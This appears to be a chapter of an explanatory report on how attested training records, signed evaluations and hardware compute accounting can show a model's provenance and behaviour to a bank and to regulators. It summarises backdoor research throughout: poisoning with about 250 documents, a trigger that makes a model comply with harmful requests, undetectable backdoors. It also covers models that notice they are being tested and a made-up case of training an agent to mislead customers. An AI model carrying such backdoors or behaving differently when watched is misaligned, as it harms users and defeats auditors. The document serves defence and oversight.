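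## What an attested checkpoint shows about the model's behaviour

If Larch trains on confidential GPUs, uses a disk image the auditor has approved, and signs the finished checkpoint inside the VM, the bank has good evidence of how Larch made the model. But the bank mainly wants to know how the model will treat its customers, which requires different evidence.

### Six claims and their evidence

The table below lists the claims that people make about an attested model. These extend the four claims about training data to the whole model. Each row gives an example in which its claim is false even though the one above it is true.

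| Claim | Evidence needed | How it can still be false |
|---|---|---|
| These bytes are unaltered | A signature over the file's digest | |
| This platform produced them | Provenance signed by the platform's control plane | Someone trained the model on a workstation and then signed it |
| They came from the declared inputs | The platform's own record of what it loaded, a replay or a proof of training | The training team wrote the list of datasets, and the platform signed it unchecked |
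| They came from nothing else | A platform that blocks undeclared inputs, or an exact rerun | The script downloaded 50,000 more conversations |
| Reviewers approved the process | Signed reviews of the code, settings and data | One engineer declared everything but showed it to nobody |
| The model behaves acceptably | Tests of the finished model and monitoring in use | The reviewers overlooked a problem |

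The bank could make a rule about which sources can support which claims. Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, proposes such a rule for engineering work by AI agents. Each source of evidence has a fixed list of properties it may establish, and the system rejects evidence offered for any other property. For example, a bill of materials can't establish that a product meets its requirements. A passing result also can't cancel a failing one for the same claim. Koch has tested the software only on encoded scenarios, but the bank could apply the rule by hand.

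Koch points out that a signed approval may refer to an earlier version, so Larch's reviewers should sign the digests of the exact code and data manifest they approve. SLSA's Source track can supply evidence that code was reviewed, but nobody has an equally good method for a dataset too large to read.

If Larch keeps its code secret, it could use the method in *Attestable Audit* (2026), which runs an automated check on source code inside a TEE and ties the result to the code's digest. The prototype runs Bandit, which looks for security mistakes in Python scripts. A clean result could reassure the bank about careless programming, but Bandit can't detect a bad training recipe.

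### A harmful recipe, truthfully declared

Suppose Larch's owner also sells insurance. Larch adds 5,000 invented conversations in which the support agent steers worried customers towards the owner's policies, and it lists them in the data manifest. The platform loads only the data in the manifest. Two Larch employees sign their approval because they want this result. The first five claims are all true, but the model will mislead the bank's customers.

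Atlas, the system Spoczynski and colleagues designed, checks for dependencies that a dishonest producer left out, but Larch left nothing out. The bank therefore needs a reviewer who doesn't work for Larch and can read the data.

The record would still help in a dispute. If a court ordered Larch to hand over its training data, Larch couldn't substitute a cleaner dataset, because the substitute wouldn't match the signed root.

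### Poisoned documents in declared data

An honest developer can also train on data that someone else has poisoned. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures how many malicious documents it took to teach a model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much text and on twice as much. Each training set had 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered randomly through it. They trained every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

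The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250. The researchers measured success by how much the perplexity of the model's text rose after the trigger. They counted a rise of 50 as success, and the rises exceeded 200 by the end of training. The largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't dilute the effect. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

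The backdoor in the main experiment only made the model produce gibberish, which Souly and colleagues chose because they could measure it without fine-tuning the model first. Gibberish would be a nuisance to the bank, but much less serious than leaked account details. In a separate experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. The study doesn't show whether 250 documents would be enough to backdoor models with many more than 13 billion parameters.

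The paper's fine-tuning experiments are closer to Larch's situation. Poisoned examples made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, but it still refused them without the trigger. Here too, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data.

The data manifest would list all 250 poisoned documents without identifying them as poisoned, and random sampling would probably miss them. If documents average 1,000 tokens, an auditor would have to read about 3.1 million of the 260 million documents in the largest model's training set to have a 95% chance of encountering a poisoned one. The auditor would notice gibberish but might not recognize a well-written document as malicious.

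### Backdoors that efficient tests can't find

Testing the finished model may not expose a backdoor either. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that decides on loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change a few details of any application so that the model approves it.

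Let h be an honestly trained model and h′ a backdoored one. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test T, the difference

|Pr[T(h) = 1] − Pr[T(h′) = 1]|

is negligible. In other words, no test that runs in a reasonable time does meaningfully better than guessing which model is which.

The first of the paper's two main results applies to any classifier, provided the tester can only submit inputs and see outputs. Finding even one input on which the clean and backdoored versions differ would then require breaking a digital signature scheme. The second result applies to certain simple models that rely on randomly generated features, and it holds even if the tester has the weights and the training data. Here the trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard, including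 some on which modern cryptography relies.

Provenance helps with the first kind of backdoor because the trainer has to add something to the model. An isolated platform would record the program that added it, and a reviewer might notice that program. Provenance doesn't help with tampered random numbers if the record just includes whatever numbers the trainer chose, because a replay with the same numbers would give the same weights and a proof of training would pass.

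Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier supply the random numbers, that the trainer prove it drew them properly, or that several independent servers generate them together. Larch could derive every random number from a seed that the auditor publishes after Larch has committed to its code and data. This would add almost no work and seems worth doing, even though the proof about tampered random numbers doesn't extend to large language models.

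*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives another reason to control the randomness. It considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels on poisoned examples, meaning the outputs the model learns to give. Training must learn such a backdoor's trigger rule from those examples, so a defender with the same number of labelled examples can rerun the training and learn the rule too. Training therefore can't install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor was both effective and impossible to reconstruct.

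This result is only partly reassuring. The defender needs representative examples of the trigger, so the result applies to working out a backdoor's rule after someone has found signs of it. It also excludes training inputs that an attacker has optimised using a secret key. But a good provenance record would make Kaneko's conditions more realistic. It could show that nobody tampered with the code or the random numbers, and if investigators identified the poisoned source, they could use the manifest to find the attacker's own examples.

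### What provenance prevents

None of these attackers had to swap a file secretly. Provenance is much more effective against attackers who do, such as an intruder who replaces approved conversations before training, an employee who replaces the merged weights afterwards, or a dishonest model hub that serves a file with another model's signature. In each case, a digest fails to match and the bank rejects the model.

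The attacker then has to work through the recorded process, as the TanStack attackers did when they ran their code inside the real release workflow. But a malicious change to Larch's training code would leave investigators a commit and the name of an approver.

Provenance also makes reviews more useful, because the auditor knows that the training recipe produced the released model. Other experts can check the same recipe later if they suspect a mistake. Without provenance, an auditor could spend weeks on a recipe that Larch never used.

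### Tracing a bad dataset

Tan and colleagues expect good audit trails to make investigations after an incident faster and more reliable. Suppose Larch learns that a file of conversations with the digest b7710c contains poisoned examples. Its attestations form a graph in which each link runs from an input to an output. Larch stores these links in a database table, along with a link from each data file to every manifest that lists it:

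| Input | Output | Step |
|---|---|---|
| b7710c | e3026b | Listed in the August manifest |
| b7710c | 52cc8e | Listed in the September manifest |
| e3026b | 4be19c | Fine-tuning of the support model |
| 52cc8e | a90e17 | Fine-tuning of a sales model |
| 4be19c | 90d3f2 | Preference training of the adapter |
| 4be19c | 6a71bb | Adapter merge |
| 90d3f2 | 6a71bb | Adapter merge |
| 6a71bb | c20e58 | Format conversion |
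| c20e58 | f58a04 | Quantization |
| 77b2d0 | 3fe8c1 | Fine-tuning of a billing model |

This query finds everything that descends from the bad file:

```
WITH RECURSIVE affected(digest) AS (
  SELECT 'b7710c'
  UNION
  SELECT links.output
  FROM links
  JOIN affected ON links.input = affected.digest
)
SELECT digest FROM affected;
```

The query starts with b7710c and repeatedly adds the outputs of everything found so far. The first round adds the two manifests, and the second adds the support and sales models. The third adds the adapter and the merged model. The fourth adds the 16-bit file, and the fifth adds the 4-bit file that the bank uses. A sixth round finds nothing new, so it stops. Larch now has six files of weights to withdraw or test and can leave the billing model alone.

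The same query works for a malicious software library if the table links each library version to the container images that include it. Larch can also search backwards. If the support and sales models misbehave in the same way, it can start with the ancestors they share.

The query returns models that the file could have affected, and some of them may be harmless. It may also miss affected models. If the sales model had written practice answers for the billing model, the query would find that link only if the billing manifest listed the sales model's digest.

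### Binding test results to the checkpoint

To connect behaviour to a checkpoint, someone has to test the checkpoint and sign the result together with the checkpoint's digest. Developers already publish accuracy figures in model cards, but readers have to take them on trust. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) generates such figures inside a TEE and calls signed descriptions of datasets, models and individual answers "property cards".

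For an accuracy test, a program in the TEE hashes the model M and the test data D, runs the test, and signs

Sign(H(M), H(D), a)

where a is the accuracy. The verifier keeps a list of approved measuring programs and the properties that each may report, much as Koch recommends. Cards can refer to the same digests, so the bank could link one answer to a model, the model to its test score and training data, and the data to a statistic such as its share of women.

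Duddu and colleagues measured how much time this adds to a job that already runs in a TEE:

| Attested job | Added time |
|---|---|
| Measuring a property of a dataset | 0.36% to 2.05% |
| Training | At most 0.32% |
| Testing accuracy | At most 0.35% |
| One answer, with a new hardware attestation report | 40% to 3,955% |
| One answer, signed with a key created at startup | 17% to 117% |

Single answers have such high overheads because the smallest model responds in under a millisecond, while the hardware attestation takes about 29 milliseconds. The paper lists the last row as 0.17% to 1.17%, but its timings give figures 100 times higher. All the tests ran on a CPU, and the largest model had only 14.7 million parameters.

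*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models. The design also suits a developer and an auditor who don't trust each other. The developer sends encrypted weights to a TEE, and the auditor sends encrypted test questions, so neither sees the other's files. The TEE runs the test and publishes a signed record of the score and the digests of the model, test code and questions. Keeping the questions secret also stops the developer from training on them.

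The prototype tested a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Testing cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on an ordinary CPU and $0.12 on a GPU. The paper reports an overhead of 2.2 times the CPU cost and 21.7 times the GPU cost, but the second figure compares the ordinary CPU with the GPU. The prototype actually cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. A test of a million tokens would take just over six days, compared with under an hour and a half on the GPU.

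Schnabl and colleagues expected a version on confidential GPUs to have an overhead of about five times. Inference on such GPUs has since shown only small slowdowns, so the overhead could be much lower.

They also propose letting a developer test a quantized copy and then deploy the original. The bank shouldn't accept this, because quantization can change a model's behaviour. In their tests, the 4-bit model scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge benchmark and the 16-bit model 58.9%.

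### Why an attested score is still only a test score

The signature proves that the program ran and produced the score, but as Duddu and colleagues note, an attestation does not guarantee that the computation was correct. If the test code marks rude answers as polite, the TEE will still sign the misleading score.

A correct test still covers only a sample of what users might type. In Schnabl and colleagues' prototype, the model gave toxic answers to 12 of 500 prompts (2.4%). With so few cases, the true rate for similar prompts could plausibly be from 1.4% to 4.1%. The sample would also almost certainly miss a secret trigger phrase.

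The model may also behave differently because it can tell that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of six models differed between test prompts and ordinary ones. A simple classifier could separate the two with a score above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This shows that the models contain information about whether they are being tested, but not that they act on it. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model's outputs referred to being tested so often.

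*EvalDetectBench* (2026) warns that a model's ability to detect tests can bias results in either direction. A model might behave well because it detects a test, or badly because it detects a simulation without real consequences. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) concludes from experiments on 37 open models that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured. A TEE hides the test from the developer, but the model still has to read the questions and may recognise them as a test.

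The bank can get some evidence beyond the test by recording how the model behaves in use. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the TEE can sign each answer together with the prompt and the model's digest and published score. A customer who receives a harmful answer could then show a regulator that it came from the model that passed the audit.

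## Training records as evidence for regulators and compute thresholds

Developers can test a finished model only after spending most of the money to build it. Lawmakers wanted an earlier warning sign, and several chose the amount of computation used in training. A developer can estimate this before a run starts, and it tends to rise with the model's capabilities. Regulators mostly rely on the developer's own figure, which attested training records could help them check.

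### What developers must document

The European Union's AI Act measures training in floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The Commission can change this threshold, which was still 10²⁵ in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* as of the 27 July 2026 version.

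The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, which the Commission's AI Office can request. They must also give companies that build on the model a separate description, which covers the type and provenance of the training data, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of free, open-source models must publish the summary but don't have to produce the other two documents unless the model poses systemic risk.

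Annex XI of the Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the technical documentation to include the number of data points, how the developer obtained and selected them, the training time, the number of operations and the energy used. Larch's provenance statement already contains the run's start and finish times and the root of its data manifest. Larch could add a field for the number of operations.

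A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that training its model will take more than 10²⁵ operations. Companies reserve chips long before they use them, so the guidelines call for an estimate before the main pretraining run begins. In the notification, the developer gives the number of operations to two significant figures and explains how it estimated that number. A developer that expects to stay below the threshold must keep tracking its total, because any later training it does counts towards the same model's total.

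Companies that modify someone else's model usually don't take on these duties. Under the guidelines, they normally become responsible as providers only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Suppose the developer of Larch's 8-billion-parameter base model trained it on 15 trillion tokens, which takes about 7.2 × 10²³ operations. Larch would then become a provider at 2.4 × 10²³ operations. Its fine-tuning run used 16 H100s for just under ten hours. At 40% of their top speed, that is about 2.2 × 10²⁰ operations, or roughly a thousandth of the threshold.

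If Larch couldn't find out or estimate the base model's total, the threshold under the guidelines would be a third of 10²³, or a third of 10²⁵ for a base model with systemic risk. Larch would still be far below either figure. A company that does become a provider has to document only its own changes and new data. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the modified one falls into the same class, and the company must notify the Commission.

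California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's. Compute the developer later uses for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning also counts toward the threshold. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

None of these laws requires developers to sign their training records. Ansari found in April 2026 that the EU, the US and the UK had all relied on self-reported compute figures, and that none had an independent technical way to check them. The AI Act requires a notification to include the information needed to "demonstrate" that a model meets the threshold, but under the guidelines developers are mainly expected to supply a compute figure and the method used to calculate it. Signed records would be stronger evidence, and developers have had more reason to keep them since 2 August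 2026, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the Commission's research centre, recommends that notifications also include the chips assigned to each phase of training, the expected efficiency, the size of the dataset, and the shortest and longest planned duration. These would all be forecasts, since the developer would send them just before the run. A signed record of the run would later let the regulator compare the plan with what happened.

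### Estimating a run's compute in two ways

Suppose a developer called Alder trains a language model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The guidelines describe two ways to estimate C, the number of operations. The first uses the number of parameters P and the number of training tokens D:

C ≈ 6PD = 6 × (400 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 3.6 × 10²⁵

For each token, the forward pass takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and the backward pass adds about four more operations.

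The second estimate uses the number of chips N, the time L in seconds, each chip's top speed H in operations per second, and the utilization U, which is the share of that speed the job achieved. Alder used 16,000 H100s for 66 days, at 40% of their top speed of 989 teraFLOP/s (trillion operations per second):

C = NLHU = 16,000 × 5,702,400 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.4 ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁵

The model is above the EU threshold and below California's by either estimate. The two estimates use different parts of the training record, so a false entry in one part may conflict with the other.

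| Figure | Evidence in an attested record | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| 400 billion parameters | The digest of the weights, which an auditor can match to the file before counting | A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token |
| 15 trillion tokens | The data manifest and the range of sequences used in each segment | The job may have read undeclared data |
| 16,000 chips | The scheduler's record, or hardware attestation reports | Other chips may have done part of the work |
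| 66 days | The start and finish times of each segment | A developer that runs its own platform can falsify the times |
| 989 teraFLOP/s | The chip type and number format | An H100 is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit |
| 40% utilization | The training log | The developer may have calculated it from the first estimate |

Utilization is the weakest of these figures. Engineers commonly calculate it by dividing 6PD by the number of operations the chips could have done at full speed. If Alder did this, its two estimates would always agree, so comparing them would be pointless. An auditor needs a separate measurement, such as the speed of a short replay on part of the same cluster. Alder's figures imply about 164 tokens per second per chip. If the replay runs at close to that speed, training on 15 trillion tokens would have taken the whole cluster about 66 days.

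Suppose Alder wants to avoid the EU threshold and declares only 4 trillion tokens. The first formula gives 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations, just below 10²⁵. But if the scheduler's record still lists 16,000 chips for 66 days, the two figures together imply utilization under 11%. There could be an innocent explanation, such as weeks of hardware trouble, but the auditor would know to ask for the logs.

A mismatch in the other direction can show conclusively that the record leaves out machines. Suppose it listed only 4,000 H100s for a 16-bit run on 15 trillion tokens. Even at full speed, those chips could have done only 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations in 66 days, so Alder must have done some of the training on other machines.

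Erben and colleagues suggest treating the two estimates as evidence of non-compliance if they differ by more than a factor of ten, or if they conflict with other information from the developer. A factor of ten is much too loose near a threshold. Alder's false figure is too low by a factor of less than four, so it would pass that part of the test.

The guidelines allow an error of up to 30%, so the true total could be about 1.2 × 10²⁵ when an honest estimate is 9.6 × 10²⁴. This margin is reasonable for a forecast. After the run, attested token counts and chip-hours should give a more accurate figure, and a regulator could ask for a correction.

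Electricity use provides a third check, as Erben and colleagues point out. At up to 700 watts each, Alder's chips alone could use about 18 gigawatt-hours in 66 days, and the power company has its own meter readings. But Annex XI allows a developer that doesn't know its energy use to estimate it from its computing resources. Such an estimate only repeats the hardware calculation, so the regulator should ask for the power company's readings.

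Under Annex XIII, also on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission may use estimated cost, time or energy in place of an operation count when it decides whether a model below the threshold should still be in the systemic-risk class.

### Training that the record leaves out

Both estimates cover only the run that Alder declared. To show that a model is below the threshold, Alder also has to show that no further training took place. That is much harder, because even a perfect record of one run contains no information about others.

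Alder could leave a run out. If the omitted run contributed to a released model, the chain of attestations would have a gap between the checkpoints before and after it. If the run produced a separate model that Alder never released, nothing in the released model's record would look wrong.

Alder could also split a run among several cloud providers so that none sees a large job. Ansari cites an analysis in which a developer disguises the training of BLOOM, about 5.8 × 10²³ operations, as 58 jobs of 10²² each. If each job started from the previous job's checkpoint, a verifier with the full chain could add up the operations. Without the full chain, the providers would have to share customer information to detect the split.

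Distillation moves much of the computation to another model. The guidelines exclude the training of the teacher, the model that the new one learns from. They do count the computation for generating synthetic training data, including data that the developer discards, unless the data is publicly accessible. Suppose Alder's 400-billion-parameter model writes 10 trillion tokens. Alder keeps the best trillion and adds 14 trillion tokens of ordinary text to train an 8-billion-parameter student. The student's total is

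2 × (400 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²) + 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 8.7 × 10²⁴

The first term is the compute for generating the text, which needs only forward passes, and the second is the compute for training the student. The student stays below 10²⁵, although its teacher took 3.6 × 10²⁵ to train. If Alder published all the generated text, the student's total would apparently fall to 7.2 × 10²³. An attested manifest can't change this rule, but if it lists the teacher's digest, the regulator at least learns that a larger model was involved.

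Post-training can take a model past the threshold after the developer has finished the pretraining record. A model at 9 × 10²⁴ operations needs a little over 10²⁴ more, which could come from reinforcement learning. The count should include the operations used to generate the model's own training answers as well as those used to update its weights. The guidelines exclude evaluations, failed experiments and the training of reward models. A platform could record the operations and purpose of every job and leave the legal calculation until later, to avoid arguments about what belongs in the total.

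To rule out undeclared training, an auditor needs an inventory of every chip that Alder can use, including rented ones, and a record of what each chip was doing. Suppose the inventory lists 50,000 H100s. Over 90 days they provide 4.5 million chip-days, and the declared run accounts for just over a million of them. At 40% utilization, a secret run of 10²⁵ operations would take about 293,000 chip-days, or 6.5% of the total. The auditor therefore has to account for at least 93.5% of the chip time to rule out a run of that size.

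Much of the remaining time probably goes to answering customers' requests, and Alder could log a training job as customer traffic. Classifiers can help tell the two apart. Ansari reports that they identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, using signals such as power, network traffic and memory use. Those tests took place in cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against developers who try to disguise their jobs.

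### Shavit's proposal and later treaty designs

In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed building such an inventory into the chips themselves. Governments could use it to enforce rules at home or to check each other's compliance with a treaty. The proposal had three parts:

1. Firmware on each training chip occasionally takes a snapshot of the model weights in its memory and stores a digest of it, or sends the digest to a server that the verifier trusts.
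2. The developer keeps a training transcript for every run, so that it can explain where any snapshot came from.
3. Governments track advanced chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody can secretly assemble a large cluster.

Inspectors would choose chips at random, read their logs and ask the owner to account for each snapshot. To protect trade secrets, the two sides would check the transcripts on a neutral cluster that both trust.

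Random sampling is better at detecting a large secret training run than at finding one false training step, because a large run should leave traces on all the chips it uses. If 5,000 chips out of a million were used in the run, inspecting about 600 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. This assumes that the logs go back far enough, that nobody has altered the firmware, and that the run used registered chips.

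The proposal also depends on detecting forged transcripts. According to Ansari, Shavit considered zero-knowledge proofs too inefficient for this and left secure, efficient checking protocols to future work. Proof-of-Training-Data and the 2026 replay systems are only partly successful attempts at such protocols.

Later designs would count operations in hardware. Ansari compares three of them:

| Design | How it works | Main weakness |
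|---|---|---|
| Existing performance counters | H100s already count operations and memory accesses, and added logic could set a limit | Firmware can access the counters, which were made for debugging |
| Embedded security blocks | Thousands of tiny circuits spread across the chip each hold an allowance and stop part of the chip when it runs out | The circuits have no single protective boundary |
| FlexHEG | A second processor in a sealed enclosure monitors everything that enters or leaves the AI chip | One flaw could defeat the system, and nobody has measured the slowdown |

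Each embedded block needs up to 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use up to 400 million, or 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion. Ansari doubts that circuits this small could also resist attacks that extract secrets by measuring their power use.

FlexHEG is the most relevant to the problem of omitted runs. Its second processor would count all of a chip's work, so a developer could show that the declared jobs account for everything the chip did. The designers are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security.

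Ansari's taxonomy rates the readiness of 20 hardware-level mechanisms. The ready ones include cloud providers' billing records, coarse power monitoring and physical inspections. On-chip metering, proofs of training and FlexHEG would be among the most useful for a treaty, but all three still need research. The ratings are one author's judgement based on published work, so classified or unpublished projects may be further along.

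Ansari cites estimates that chip makers would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that wide adoption would take another four years. If work had begun in April 2026, wide adoption would come between late 2031 and 2034. Ansari thinks the concentration of chip manufacturing that makes such rules enforceable could start to break down by about 2032, or by 2036 on a more optimistic view.

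A national regulator doesn't have to wait for new chips, because it can demand billing records and send inspectors to data centres. But inspectors need to know where to look, and training is becoming easier to spread across many sites. Startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across several continents over ordinary internet connections. In one case the machines synchronised only once every 38 minutes, which makes the traffic harder to recognise. A register of chips is a better way to find distributed training than watching for large buildings with high electricity bills.

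### Confidentiality, cost and control

Developers could object that these checks would expose trade secrets. The risk is serious for transcripts, which contain the data mix and training settings, but much smaller for totals. An auditor could compare the token counts and chip-hours with the signed records and tell the regulator only the result. Checking for omitted runs requires more disclosure, because an inventory shows how a company divides its chips between research and customers. Ansari concludes that perfect privacy and perfect verification are fundamentally in tension.

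The costs depend on the method. One proposal would locate chips by timing signals to a few dozen servers, and its designers estimate the cost at less than $1 million over several years. New circuits would cost far more, and Ansari's assessment leaves out manufacturing and power costs. A high compute threshold would limit the number of developers who need detailed checks. Erben and colleagues want thresholds to identify only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and the companies behind them can afford to keep good records. A chip register would affect many more companies, including buyers who never train a large model.

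Some critics question whether operation counts are worth verifying. Better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given level of ability, and training totals exclude the extra computation a model can use while answering a question. Erben and colleagues accept that the measure is imperfect but consider it the best available before deployment, provided that regulators keep adjusting the threshold. Their view seems right for deciding which models to examine, but a low count is poor evidence that a model is safe.

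The hardest objection to a treaty is probably that it would rely on chip makers. A few companies make the most advanced chips, so a register is practical, but those companies and their governments would control the evidence. Other countries might reasonably distrust a meter designed by a rival. Open-source designs would let every government inspect the plans, but they wouldn't rule out a flaw added at the factory.

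Tamper-evident chips would allow checks like those in nuclear inspections, because even a state would struggle to alter thousands of chips one by one without leaving traces. Ansari considers a backdoor inserted during manufacturing a more serious threat, because it would affect every chip in a production run.

Several of these designs can also disable a chip remotely, which many governments would refuse to accept. Some proposals would require several governments to consent before anyone could use that power. A treaty could instead require meters with no off switch. Inspectors would still get their evidence, and no foreign government could shut down a country's data centres, but the parties would have to punish violations by ordinary legal or diplomatic means.
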